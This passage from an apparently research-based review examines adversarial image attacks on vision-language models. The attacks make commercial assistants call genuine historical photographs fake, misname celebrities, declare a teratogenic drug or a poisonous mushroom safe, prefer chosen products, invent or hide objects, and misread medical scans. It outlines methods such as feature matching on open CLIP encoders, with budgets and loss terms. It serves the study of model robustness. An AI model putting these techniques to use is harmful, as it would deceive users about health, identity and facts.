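| Liu and Lao | Four small models | 16/255 | Any content related to the target appears | 0.756% |
| Liu and Lao | Four small models | 16/255 | Target phrase appears, verbatim or nearly so | 0.030% |

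## Do such images deceive commercial assistants?

Altered images can make commercial assistants state falsehoods that an attacker chose, although some assistants resist much better than others. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok keep their models' weights private, so the attacker computes the image on open models and relies on it to work on the private ones too. In 2023, this method mostly produced arbitrary mistakes. By 2026, researchers could get assistants to call real historical photographs fake or a dangerous medicine safe, using techniques that had been public for about ten years.

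### Bard and its rivals in 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google’s Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, altered 100 photographs at a budget of 16/255 and asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, to describe them. Their main attack pushed each photograph's features away from the original ones on three open vision encoders at once. The attack was untargeted, but the researchers counted it as a success only if Bard got the main object wrong, not just the colour, number or background.

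Bard misdescribed 22% of the pictures and refused to describe another 5%. It mistook a panda's face for a woman's and a stone castle for two men. Dong and colleagues also tried output matching on three open vision-language models, but this fooled Bard only 10% of the time, even though any wrong main object counted as a success. They suggested that the rate was lower because commercial and open models have similar vision encoders but very different language models.

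The same 100 pictures fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. These rates partly reflect how each assistant handles odd-looking pictures. Bing Chat refused 30% of the pictures because it detected the noise. GPT-4V gave vague descriptions instead, which the researchers say raised its failure rate.

Attacks seemed to succeed more often when they targeted several encoders together. In a test on 20 pictures, attacks on a single encoder succeeded 0% to 5% of the time, attacks on two succeeded 10% to 15% of the time, and attacks on all three succeeded 20% of the time. Each picture accounts for five percentage points, so the exact figures mean little, but later studies also used several encoders.

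### Choosing what the assistant reports

In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried to make models find chosen content in an altered photograph. They trained the generator that Liu and Lao later used in *VisInject*, and tested it at the same budget of 16/255. For each of 100 target pictures, they gave GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash the altered photograph and a text about the target, and asked whether the text was highly, partially or not relevant to the image.

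GPT-4o mini called the target text at least partially relevant in 38% of cases and Gemini in 31%. This is a lenient test, because the models never had to mention the target unprompted. But they didn't simply agree with everything, since the 2023 picture-matching attack by Zhao, Pang and colleagues scored 2% and 0% in the same test.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, first examined why earlier attacks failed. Their perturbations were spread almost evenly across the picture and contained little recognisable detail. Depending on the attack and the assistant, between 6% and 76% of the failed attempts produced vague answers, with words like "blurry" or "abstract", in which the assistant had detected something unusual but could not identify it.

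Their method, M-Attack, is a form of feature matching that works on a different random part of the picture at each step, using several open CLIP models together. Matching the whole picture every time produced a closer match on the open models but transferred worse, as text matching had in 2023. To measure success, the researchers had the assistant caption both the altered picture and the target, and a language model scored how similar the two captions were. A score above 0.3 counted as a success. On 100 pictures, the rates were:

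| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The paper's title claims a success rate of over 90%, which holds for OpenAI's models at 16/255 under this criterion. The researchers also labelled each target with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and counted how many appeared in the answer. GPT-4o's answers matched at least half of the keywords for 54% of the pictures and all of them for 13%. They matched none for 18% of the pictures, so at least 13 of the 95 successes contained no keyword from the target. An attacker would succeed far more often at making the assistant report roughly the right kind of scene than at making it report every detail.

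Assistants that reason at length before answering resisted the attack no better. At 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 94% of pictures with OpenAI's o1 and 81% with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0. With Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 37% without extended reasoning and 35% with it. Li and colleagues think reasoning doesn't help because it happens entirely in text, after the same vision component has misread the picture.

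In the same tests, the method that Dong and colleagues had used on Bard succeeded only 9% of the time on GPT-4o and 4% on Gemini 2.0. These assistants were different from Bard, and making an assistant describe a chosen scene is harder than making it describe any wrong object. AnyAttack succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o and 48% on Gemini 2.0. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also found that images computed on groups of open CLIP models work on commercial models.

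### Laundering AI authority

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues took this transfer as established and asked what an attacker could use it to make people believe. People already ask Grok on X whether a photograph is genuine, or ask ChatGPT which of two products to buy. If the assistant has misread the picture, its confident answer makes the attacker's claim more credible than the attacker could have made it. The researchers call this "AI authority laundering".

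The researchers assume an attacker who knows nothing about the assistant's weights, design or hidden instructions but has full access to some open vision encoders. For each attack, they choose a target image that would lead a truthful assistant to give the answer they want. To make the assistant call a medicine safe, for example, they need a picture of something that really is safe.

The researchers then used projected gradient descent to do ordinary feature matching on several open CLIP models. They did not try to invent a better algorithm because they wanted to show how much an attacker can do with the simplest known one. Unless stated otherwise, the perturbation limit was 8/255. They tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Meta, including the version of Grok that answers questions on X.

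### Real events called fake

The researchers altered eight well-known photographs so that their features matched those of the words "fake news". The photographs showed:

- the Apollo 11 moon landing
- the attacks of 11 September 2001
- the atomic bombings of Japan
- the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau
- the assassination attempt on Donald Trump in 2024
- the assassination of John F. Kennedy
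- the state funeral of Shinzo Abe
- Japan's surrender in 1945

They asked each model five times whether each picture was authentic, which gives 40 answers per model, and had GPT-4o-mini sort the answers. The table also includes their test on pictures of famous people:

| Model | Photographs called fake | Attacker's chosen person named | Real person not identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not tested | not tested |
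| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

Claude and Qwen were both fooled in less than half of cases, though Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was fooled in most cases. Seven of the eight photographs fooled every model at least once in five tries. If many people on a platform asked about the same picture, some of them would get the false answer even at Claude's rate.

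It is less clear why the models called the photographs fake. The attack is meant to make a model perceive "fake news", but the models might have noticed that the pictures really had been altered. ChatGPT said the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic rather than an authentic photo", which is literally true of the file. In a separate test, the models could use visible noise to tell which of two pictures had been manipulated. Altering the photographs towards an unrelated target, such as a bowl of fruit, would show how much the words "fake news" contributed, but the published rates are only for the "fake news" versions.

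Someone who believes the moon landing was staged will hardly care why the assistant called the photograph fake, and a screenshot of its answer can circulate without any explanation. But if the models were partly reacting to visible noise, these rates are weaker evidence of how precisely an attacker can control what a model perceives. The tests on people and products are better evidence, because noise alone would not make a model name Elon Musk.

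### People mistaken for other people

For the identity test, the researchers used photographs of ten public figures, including Elon Musk, Beyoncé, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift. They altered each person's photograph nine times, each time to make models identify the person as a different one of the other nine. They then asked four models who was shown in each of the 90 resulting pictures. As with captions, it was easier to hide what a picture showed than to replace it with something specific. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases and named the attacker's choice in 22% to 54%.

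The attack worked better between people of the same gender. Its lowest success rate, averaged over the models, was 23%, when the models had to mistake a man's photograph for a woman's. The rate never exceeded 29% for pairs involving Black celebrities, but was 62% both among white celebrities and among South Asian celebrities. Each of these groups contained only two or three people, and the researchers warn that pose, camera angle and composition could also explain the differences.

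Naming the wrong person is more damaging when the picture has context. The researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about a drug-dealing arrest to make models process it more like a picture of Musk. When asked who the article was about, Grok and Qwen named Musk in all five attempts. Gemini and Llama named neither Musk nor the actual suspect, and GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to identify anyone.

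That refusal was not dependable. When the researchers repeated the attack with a *New York Times* report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, GPT-5.4 and Claude named Musk every time, even though the article named Ahn. Only Llama consistently gave the right name. The researchers think the earlier refusals may have been a response to the subject of drug dealing.

The altered pictures also misled search engines, so an assistant that checks a picture by searching for similar ones may find support for its error. Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Trump. Google, Yandex and Bing all returned generic results for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy.

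### Medicines, food and products

Roaccutane, an acne medicine, can cause severe birth defects. The researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of its packaging so that models would mistake it for Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, then asked them whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy. GPT-5.4, Claude, Grok, Qwen and Llama said yes in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Roaccutane and gave the correct warning. The researchers also altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, so that models would mistake it for Roaccutane, and Grok warned that the painkiller would harm the baby.

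Both attacks needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual, because the medicine's name is printed on the box and the models read it well. That budget allows a colour value of 120 to become anything from 88 to 152. Many people would notice such a change on a plain white carton, so the medicine results are weak evidence for an imperceptible attack. They do show that printed text offers only limited protection against a larger change.

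Natural objects have no label to contradict the attacker. The researchers altered a picture of a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms in the world, so that a model would identify it as an edible oyster mushroom. The picture accompanied a social media post recommending the mushroom for soup, and when a user asked Grok whether it was safe, Grok said it was. Grok also recommended eating a pufferfish, and supplied a recipe, after the researchers altered its picture so that a model would identify it as a rockfish. These are single examples, reported without success rates.

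To promote a product, an attacker only has to change which product the model prefers. All the models recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch from an entry-level brand. After the researchers altered the picture of the $50 watch to make models see it as a $10,000 Rolex, all of them recommended the $50 watch. The researchers also tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser that can act on a user's behalf, on a page of Amazon search results. They replaced the picture of one smartwatch with a picture of a toy watch made of candy, which they had altered to make models see it as an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than its competitors.

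The attack can also harm a competitor. The models preferred a $400 Apple Watch to a $280 Samsung watch until the researchers altered the Apple Watch's image to make the models see it as more like a candy watch. Most of them then switched to the Samsung (all of them, according to one caption in the paper). This worked at a perturbation limit of 4/255, at which the models almost never named the attacker's chosen person in the identity test. Making one product look slightly worse is probably enough to reverse a comparison, while getting the models to name Musk requires making them see his particular face.

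### Where the attacks fail

Zhang and colleagues chose the source and target pictures by hand, and they acknowledge that some combinations work much better than others. They say the examples are not cherry-picked and support several of them with larger tests. But those tests cover only eight photographs and ten celebrities, so the rates may not hold for a news photograph or a face chosen at random.

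Legible text is the most consistent obstacle to these attacks. When the researchers altered only the photograph in a news screenshot, the attack failed on every model, so they had to alter the whole screenshot, including the text. Even then, the attack could fail if a question directed the model to the words. When asked what the article said about the person, the model read the headline, found the full article online and gave the correct name.

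Long answers can also reveal the attack. The researchers altered a picture of worn-out, unbranded shoes towards Nike Air Jordans at 16/255. Grok recommended the shoes and praised their "Air Jordan styling", which a buyer looking at the picture might question. When asked an open question about the altered Tylenol box, Grok gave the false warning and then explained it by discussing Roaccutane. When asked for a one-sentence answer, it gave the warning without the explanation. An attacker who also controls the question can therefore hide some of the evidence, but a user who asks for details may uncover it.

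The changes are sometimes visible even at 4/255 or 8/255, especially in high-resolution pictures, and the researchers concede that attentive users could detect some of them. They limited the size of the changes but did nothing else to hide them, so a more careful attacker might hide them better. However, they found that strong transfer seems to require fairly large perturbations, and the near-zero success rate for chosen identities at 4/255 supports this. White-box attacks on Qwen3-VL replaced the content of 38% of pictures at 4/255, so an attacker without access to the weights needs a considerably larger change.

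Even the lowest of these rates could be enough for an attacker who tests pictures before posting them. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the chosen person in 22.2% of cases. If attempts with different photographs succeeded independently at that rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time. But some people are probably harder to imitate than others, so repeated attempts at the same target may keep failing.

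The researchers reported their findings to xAI, which operates Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication by two months. They had received no reply when the paper appeared in May. The paper describes use by real attackers as a future possibility. Its results apply to the versions available in early 2026. A company can replace an assistant's vision encoder in any update, which could make existing altered images useless or more effective.

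### Why these images transfer better than jailbreaks

Images that make a model misread a scene transfer to commercial assistants, but jailbreak images mostly do not transfer, even between open models. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found that even images optimised on eight models together had little or no effect on others. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues found the same lack of transfer that year with models of a different design.

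Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation based on where an attack acts. Suppose a network turns an input *x* into features φ(x) and computes its output as the weighted sum w · φ(x). Another network can compute exactly the same outputs from rotated features, as long as it rotates its weights to match. If an attacker changes the input, both networks make the same mistake. If the attacker instead adds a change δ directly to the features, the outputs shift by

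w · δ in the network attacked, and w · (Qδ) in the other

where Q is the rotation between them. For a random rotation in *H* dimensions, the effect on the other network is as likely to help the attacker as to hurt, and its average size is only about √(2/(πH)) of the original effect. With 4,096 features, that is 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a picture acts on a language model much like a direct change to its features. The language model was trained on text, and the picture reaches it through a connecting layer that each developer trains separately. When they compared open vision-language models, no two had similar image features after that layer. Text jailbreaks did transfer, succeeding up to 100% of the time on some of the 14 models they had not been optimised on, though they always failed on others. Changes made to the image features just after the connecting layer also transferred,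 which suggests that the layer stops jailbreak images from transferring.

M-Attack and the authority-laundering images transfer, although this account seems to predict that no altered picture should. Gupta and colleagues did not test pictures of this kind. They probably transfer because an attacker who wants a false description does not need to control the connecting layer. If a commercial encoder also encodes the altered watch as a Rolex, the assistant's connecting layer passes "Rolex" to its language model, as it would for a real one. A jailbreak image optimised through the whole model, by contrast, depends on exact numbers that mean something else, or nothing, to another language model.

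Two earlier results fit this explanation. Dong and colleagues fooled Bard more than twice as often by attacking open encoders as by optimising a sentence on complete models. The images that Bailey and colleagues optimised to make LLaVA repeat a fixed sentence never worked on BLIP-2. That sentence was not a jailbreak, so success on other models seems to depend on whether the attack changes what the picture appears to show, not on whether the output breaks a rule. A jailbreak also has to overcome the model's training to refuse, which is not an obstacle when the user asks an ordinary question about a watch.

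Perhaps an altered image transfers well to other encoders when it contains faint but real features of the target, which many encoders pick up and most people overlook. Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and optimised it to match the words "Elon Musk is smoking". The result contained a visible figure resembling Musk with a cigarette, and fragments of the words. When they gave it to Grok as the basis for a new image, Grok produced a realistic picture of Musk smoking. By contrast, the perturbations in the 2023 study by Zhao, Pang and colleagues showed no trace of their targets and transferred poorly to LLaVA.

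## Can an attack make a model invent or overlook objects?

Vision-language models sometimes mention objects that are not in a picture, even an unaltered one. Researchers call this object hallucination. An attacker can try to make it more frequent, or can choose a particular object for the model to add or overlook. Choosing an object has worked better so far, succeeding in 70% to 77% of cases on open models. An attack designed to increase hallucination in general mostly added only a few percentage points.

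### Counting invented objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues introduced the usual measure for captions, CHAIR, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). It compares the objects a caption mentions with those that people have labelled in the photograph or named in their own captions. There are two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with at least one invented object / all captions

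Suppose a model captions three photographs:

| In the photograph | In the caption | Invented | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, frisbee, person | dog, frisbee, person | none | none |
| table, chair, cup | table, chair, cup, fork, bottle | fork, bottle | none |
| bus, car, person | bus, car | none | person |

Two of the ten objects mentioned are invented, so CHAIRᵢ is 20%. One caption in three contains an invention, so CHAIRₛ is 33%. Neither figure reflects the missing person, which makes CHAIR a poor test for an attack that makes a model overlook objects. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects present that the captions mention. In this example, recall is eight out of nine, or 89%.

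CHAIR scores also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA to "Generate a short caption of the image", and 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description" instead, the captions were longer and 62.7% contained one. Comparing scores for altered and unaltered pictures therefore means little unless both use the same prompt and length limit.

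Li and colleagues proposed asking yes-or-no questions instead, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Their test, POPE, asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects. The absent objects can be random, common across the whole collection, or likely to appear with the objects in the picture. Li and colleagues call this last kind "adversarial", although nobody has altered the pictures. InstructBLIP, a model related to BLIP-2, answered 88.7% of questions correctly when the absent objects were random, 81.4% when they were common and 74.4% when they were adversarial.

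For the photograph of the table, POPE might ask about a table, a chair, a cup, a fork, a bottle and a zebra. A model that says yes to everything except the zebra gets four of six answers right. Three of its five yes answers are correct (a precision of 60%), and it confirms every object that is present (a recall of 100%). The main POPE score, F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 1.0 / (0.6 + 1.0) = 75%

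A model that always says yes would still score 67%. LLaVA said yes to 99% of the adversarial questions and scored 67.0%. If a model like that answers yes to "Is there a gun in this image?", the answer is evidence that an attack worked only if the model said no before the attack. Researchers still use both tests. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) reports CHAIR for detailed descriptions, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE.

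### What the attacker wants

An attacker must choose in advance which object the model should invent, such as a gun on a table, or overlook, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. The attack succeeds if the model's answer includes the invented object or omits the real one, and it works best if nothing else in the answer changes.

An attacker can also try to make a model invent things more often without choosing what it invents. This requires no target text or picture. It could make a service unreliable, but it is a poor way to spread a particular lie.

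### The attention-sink attack

When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to one. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the weight from nearly every later token, although it often means little. In LLaVA-1.5's answers, up to 73.5% of the sinks were tokens such as commas and articles.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage in the Eyes*, found that text written after an attention sink matches the picture less well than text written before it. They attribute this to the sample answers in the training data, many of which GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 tended to describe the picture first and then add a summary, minor details or speculation. Models trained on such answers drift away from the picture in the same way, and the sink appears about where the drift begins. The sink's features resemble the average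 of the picture and the prompt, so later tokens may use it as a rough summary in place of the picture itself.

The attack tries to create such sinks. In each of 30 rounds, the attacker has the model describe the current picture and finds the token in the answer whose features *h* are closest to the average features *h̄* of the picture and prompt. The attacker then changes the picture to reduce

loss = attention loss + max(0, σ − cos(h, h̄))

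The attention loss falls as later tokens give more weight to the chosen token. The second term pulls that token's features towards the average. It stops when their similarity reaches a preset level σ, because Wang and colleagues want the summary to stay incomplete. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 first described a man with a bowl of cereal. By round 18, the sink had moved from the word "items" to a punctuation mark, and the model described a woman instead.

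The researchers tested four open models. GPT-4 checked every sentence of their descriptions against human annotations, which also covered attributes and relationships. The table gives the percentage of sentences that contained an invention, along with the results for random noise of the same strength:

| Model | Unaltered | Attack, 2/255 | Noise, 2/255 | Attack, 8/255 | Noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
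| InstructBLIP | 62.9 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 66.8 | 60.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6 | 60.3 | 57.4 | 65.1 | 57.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 58.7 |
| Shikra | 53.0 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 56.3 | 51.8 |

By this measure, more than half the sentences were already wrong with unaltered images. At 8/255, the attack raised that share by three to six percentage points. At 2/255, random noise raised it as much as the attack did on Shikra, and more than the attack did on MiniGPT-4. Yet stronger noise had almost no effect on MiniGPT-4, which suggests that the measurement can vary by several points. The evidence at 8/255 is better, because the attack had a larger effect than noise on all four models. It also had a larger effect than noise at 8/255 when the models always chose the most probable next token, and in that setting it added 10.3 points on Shikra.

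The introduction to *Mirage in the Eyes* reports increases of up to 10.90% in invented sentences and 12.74% in invented words. Both figures come from one pairing, where the researchers computed the attack images on LLaVA-1.5 and tested them on Shikra. In the other eleven pairings of two different models, the change in invented sentences ranged from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 6.1. On the commercial models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the share of invented words rose by 3.4 and 5.3 points.

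GPT-4's estimates may also overstate the effect. In a check on LLaVA-1.5, the attack added 5.1 points according to two human experts and 7.9 according to GPT-4. On MiniGPT-4, the increases were 2.8 and 3.0 points, respectively.

### Hiding an object without a replacement

Hiding an object from a model can also make the model invent another. When researchers blurred or masked the chickens in a photograph of a fence, the model reported dogs or cows. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) argues that crude concealment leaves a hole in the image features, which the language model fills with a plausible guess. The paper presents concealment partly as a way to protect privacy, but an attacker could use it to make a model overlook a hazard.

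Their method makes the object's features look like background. The attacker needs the model's weights and a box drawn around the object. The optimisation then minimises, over four late layers of the vision encoder,

loss = Σ (L_stat + L_dict + L_pres) + 0.001 · L_tv

- L_stat matches the average and spread of the features inside the box to those outside it.
- L_dict pulls each visual token inside the box towards a weighted mixture of background tokens, with the most similar ones counting most.
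- L_pres penalises any change to the background tokens.
- L_tv keeps neighbouring pixels similar, so that the change looks smooth.

If a person is sitting on a park bench, for example, the method moves the person's tokens towards a blend of the bench and grass tokens. On InstructBLIP, it hid the object 91% of the time when it targeted late layers, but only 22% of the time when it targeted early ones, where the features mostly describe edges and textures.

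Guesmi and Shafique compared their method with plain masking and two earlier attacks. VIP suppresses the model's attention to the object's region, and PRM disrupts patch features across the picture. The ranges below cover InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA-1.5 on COCO photographs:

| Method | Object hidden | Original objects still mentioned | Mentioned objects that are new and unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
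| Masking | 100% | 37–41% | 59–63% |
| PRM | 63–80% | 54–60% | 40–46% |
| VIP | 80–88% | 42–48% | 52–58% |
| Guesmi and Shafique | 89–95% | 77–82% | 18–23% |

The researchers produced the last column by using an object detector to search for every object that appeared only in the new caption and counting those it could not find.

The last two columns have different definitions and different denominators, yet they add up to exactly 100% for every method and model. The same is true of the ImageNet results, except for VIP on LLaVA, where they add up to 110%. Independent measurements would hardly ever do this, so one column may have been calculated from the other. If so, there is good evidence that the new method preserves more of the original description, but little separate evidence that it keeps models from inventing objects. The abstract's claim that the method cuts hallucination "by up to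 3×" also depends on the VIP result on LLaVA.

The comparison also doesn't show that gaps cause hallucination, because the new method explicitly protects the background, and that protection could account for much of its advantage. Adding the same protection to VIP would make the comparison fairer.

The method also sometimes replaces the hidden object with another. In a picture of a coral reef, the model reported a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. Guesmi and Shafique call this a semantic substitution that suits the scene, but a user would still be told about an animal that is not there. They concede that repeated yes-or-no questions about the region may reveal what it contains.

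The perturbation budget was 0.2, or 51/255, more than six times the 8/255 common in other studies. The structural similarity between the original and altered pictures was high, at 0.94 to 0.96. But this score is an average over the whole picture, and the method alters the area around one object, so a high score could hide a visible patch.

### Changing one object and leaving the rest

*ADVEDM* (2025) describes two attacks on models that control robots and cars, one to remove an object and one to add an object. The attacker needs only the model's vision and text encoders. To remove an object, the attacker finds the image patches whose features best match its name and pushes those features towards the features of blank patches. To add one, the attacker picks an empty stretch of background and pulls its features towards those of a generated picture of the object. Both attacks penalise changes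 to the rest of the scene.

On COCO photographs, averaged over five open models, the results were:

| Attack | Success | Other content preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the features of a whole target picture | 85.2% | 11.3% |
| Removing one object | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| Adding one object | 70.2% | 71.6% |

The single-object attacks succeeded somewhat less often but preserved about six times as much of the description. They still lost around 30% of the other content, so the typical description changed in more than the targeted object. The removal attack pushes patches towards blankness, which is close to the kind of gap that Guesmi and Shafique warn about, yet it preserved two-thirds of the other content. This suggests that protecting the background matters at least as much as avoiding a gap.

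*V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes models mistake one object for another, such as a banana for an apple, without using those models' weights. This is difficult because the encoder's finished features for the banana patch also describe the desk around it. The attack therefore targets value features, which are what each patch contributes to the encoder's last attention layer before that layer mixes the patches together. These features matched object names better than the finished patch features did. For "dog", the best match scored 0.28, compared with 0.22.

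The attack selects the patches that resemble the word "banana", then lowers their similarity to "banana" and raises their similarity to "apple". It does this on several open encoders so that the image will also work on other models. Nie and colleagues report an average gain of 36% in success rate over earlier methods, on models including LLaVA and GPT-4o. They score a full substitution as 1, a partial one as 0.5 and none as 0. This score does not measure whether the rest of the answer stayed correct, so *ADVEDM* provides better evidence on that.

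### Do induced and ordinary hallucinations share a cause?

Ordinary hallucinations reflect which objects are common in the training data and which often appear together. Li and colleagues found that 42% to 55% of the objects four models invented were among the ten most common in COCO. In photographs with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with one.

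The attention-sink attack seems to exploit the same tendencies. It made LLaVA-1.5 add a person at the foot of a clock tower and MiniGPT-4 add onlookers to a picture of a surfer. The attacker didn't choose these additions, which are typical of what the models invent without an attack. Strengthening the sinks modestly increased the rate of invention, which is some evidence that sinks contribute to it.

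OPERA, a method that reduces ordinary hallucination by penalising sinks as the model writes, offers another test. If both kinds of hallucination come from sinks, it should help against the attack too. Wang and colleagues say their attack broke OPERA, but their figures for invented sentences are mixed:

| Model | Unaltered, no OPERA | Unaltered, OPERA | Attack at 8/255, no OPERA | Attack at 8/255, OPERA |
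|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.6% | 50.3% | 65.1% | 55.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 58.1% | 43.7% | 64.6% | 59.0% |

On LLaVA-1.5, OPERA lowered the hallucination rate by about nine points whether or not the image had been attacked, which is consistent with natural and attack-induced hallucinations sharing a cause. On MiniGPT-4, the attack removed most of OPERA's benefit. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA was designed for naturally occurring attention sinks and works less well against deliberate ones.

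Attacks with a chosen target look different. The attacks in *ADVEDM* and *V-Attack* change the image features before the language model writes anything, and they do not use the language model at all. When an attacker makes BLIP-2 report a mushroom in place of a girl blowing bubbles, the language model is describing the features it received rather than guessing from which objects usually appear together.

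Attacks that raise a model's overall rate of hallucination therefore probably amplify ordinary hallucination, while attacks that target a chosen object mostly bypass it. If so, making a model rely more on the picture should help against the first kind of attack but could make a chosen falsehood more convincing, because the falsehood is already in the picture's features. A direct test would be to measure whether encoders trained to resist adversarial images also reduce ordinary hallucination.

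### Why one false detail is hard to catch

A user who checks three of a description's ten claims at random is certain to find an error if all ten are false, but has a 30% chance if only one is false. The claims that pass the check then make the rest more believable, as they do in descriptions that merge two scenes.

*ADVEDM* similarly argues that a driving system is more likely to act on an altered picture if only one object has changed. If the system's instructions describe a road but the picture makes it perceive something else entirely, the contradiction tends to produce an error report or an unusable answer. If only a pedestrian is missing, the rest of the scene still matches the instructions, and the car acts on the result. In the study's driving tests, the single-object attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time. People may respond differently, but they too have less reason to suspect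 an answer that fits the situation.

Asking the model to confirm a detail is a weak check. On unaltered pictures, InstructBLIP said yes to all 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions, and MiniGPT-4 said yes to 961 of 1,034. Many of those objects were there, but the confirmation depends on the same image features as the caption, so it is likely to repeat the same mistake. An overlooked object is even harder to catch, because the description contains no false claim for the user to check.

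## Can altered scans produce false medical findings?

Small changes to a medical image can make a vision-language model report a disease the patient doesn't have or miss one the patient has. Researchers have shown this with retinal photographs, images of skin lesions, X-rays and several other kinds of scan. In the clearest experiments, though, the attacker could make the diagnosis wrong but couldn't choose which wrong diagnosis the model gave.

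### Fraud as a motive

Concern about altered scans predates models that write reports. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues attacked three image classifiers: one for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. Three of the four researchers also co-wrote an article on the subject in *Science* in 2019.

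On unaltered images, the classifiers were right 88% to 95% of the time. Projected gradient descent with full access to the classifiers reduced accuracy to 0% on all three tasks, at a budget of 0.02 (about 5/255 if colour values run from 0 to 1). Images computed instead on separately trained classifiers of the same design reduced accuracy to 0.01% on retinas, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin. Each classifier had only two possible answers, so making it wrong also made it give the answer the attacker wanted.

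Finlayson and colleagues thought medicine was unusually vulnerable to these attacks because so much money depends on a diagnosis. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011, and the case of a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. If an insurer required an algorithm to confirm from a photograph that each operation was needed, a dishonest doctor could alter the photographs so that the algorithm always gave that result. An insurer could alter mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for eye surgery. A drug company might alter the chest scans in a trial so that tumours measure smaller.

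Submitting a picture of someone else's melanoma would be simpler than altering an image, but software could detect the swap. Retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or with everything the same doctor has submitted. An adversarial change leaves the features that identify the patient in place. It would also be hard to expose in borderline cases, where specialists disagree about the correct diagnosis.

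These scenarios were hypothetical and depended on insurers and regulators letting algorithms make decisions. The attacker is an insider who controls the image before anyone else sees it, which makes the attack much easier than fooling a stranger's AI assistant with a picture posted online.

### Disease invented and disease erased

LLaVA-Med is a medical version of LLaVA that answers questions about scans. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked a variant that uses MedITok as its vision encoder. MedITok replaces its features with the nearest entries in a fixed list, called a codebook, and the language model works from those entries.

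The attack needs only MedITok's published weights. It pushes the features towards the boundary at which the nearest entry changes, and then as far beyond it as the budget allows. The attacker doesn't use the question, the correct diagnosis or the language model. The researchers tested 20 chest X-rays, 20 retinal photographs and 20 skin images, and first asked what kind of image each one was or which part of the body it showed. The table gives the share of answers that stayed correct, out of 99 that were correct before the attack:

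| Budget | Full attack | Attack that stops at the boundary | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 59% | 96% | 99% |
| 4/255 | 13% | 97% | 99% |
| 8/255 | 1% | 98% | 98% |

Both versions of the attack changed nearly all the codebook entries, but only the full attack, which moved the features about twice as far, ruined the answers. An entry just across a boundary presumably means much the same as the original, so the number of changed entries is a poor measure of the danger to a patient.

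The diagnostic questions left fewer cases to study. At 8/255, LLaVA-Med reported diabetic eye disease in all seven healthy retinas that it had originally judged correctly, and missed the disease in three of ten diseased ones. In one example, it described an advanced form of the disease, with new blood vessels, in a healthy eye. It also called all six malignant skin lesions benign and two of ten benign ones malignant.

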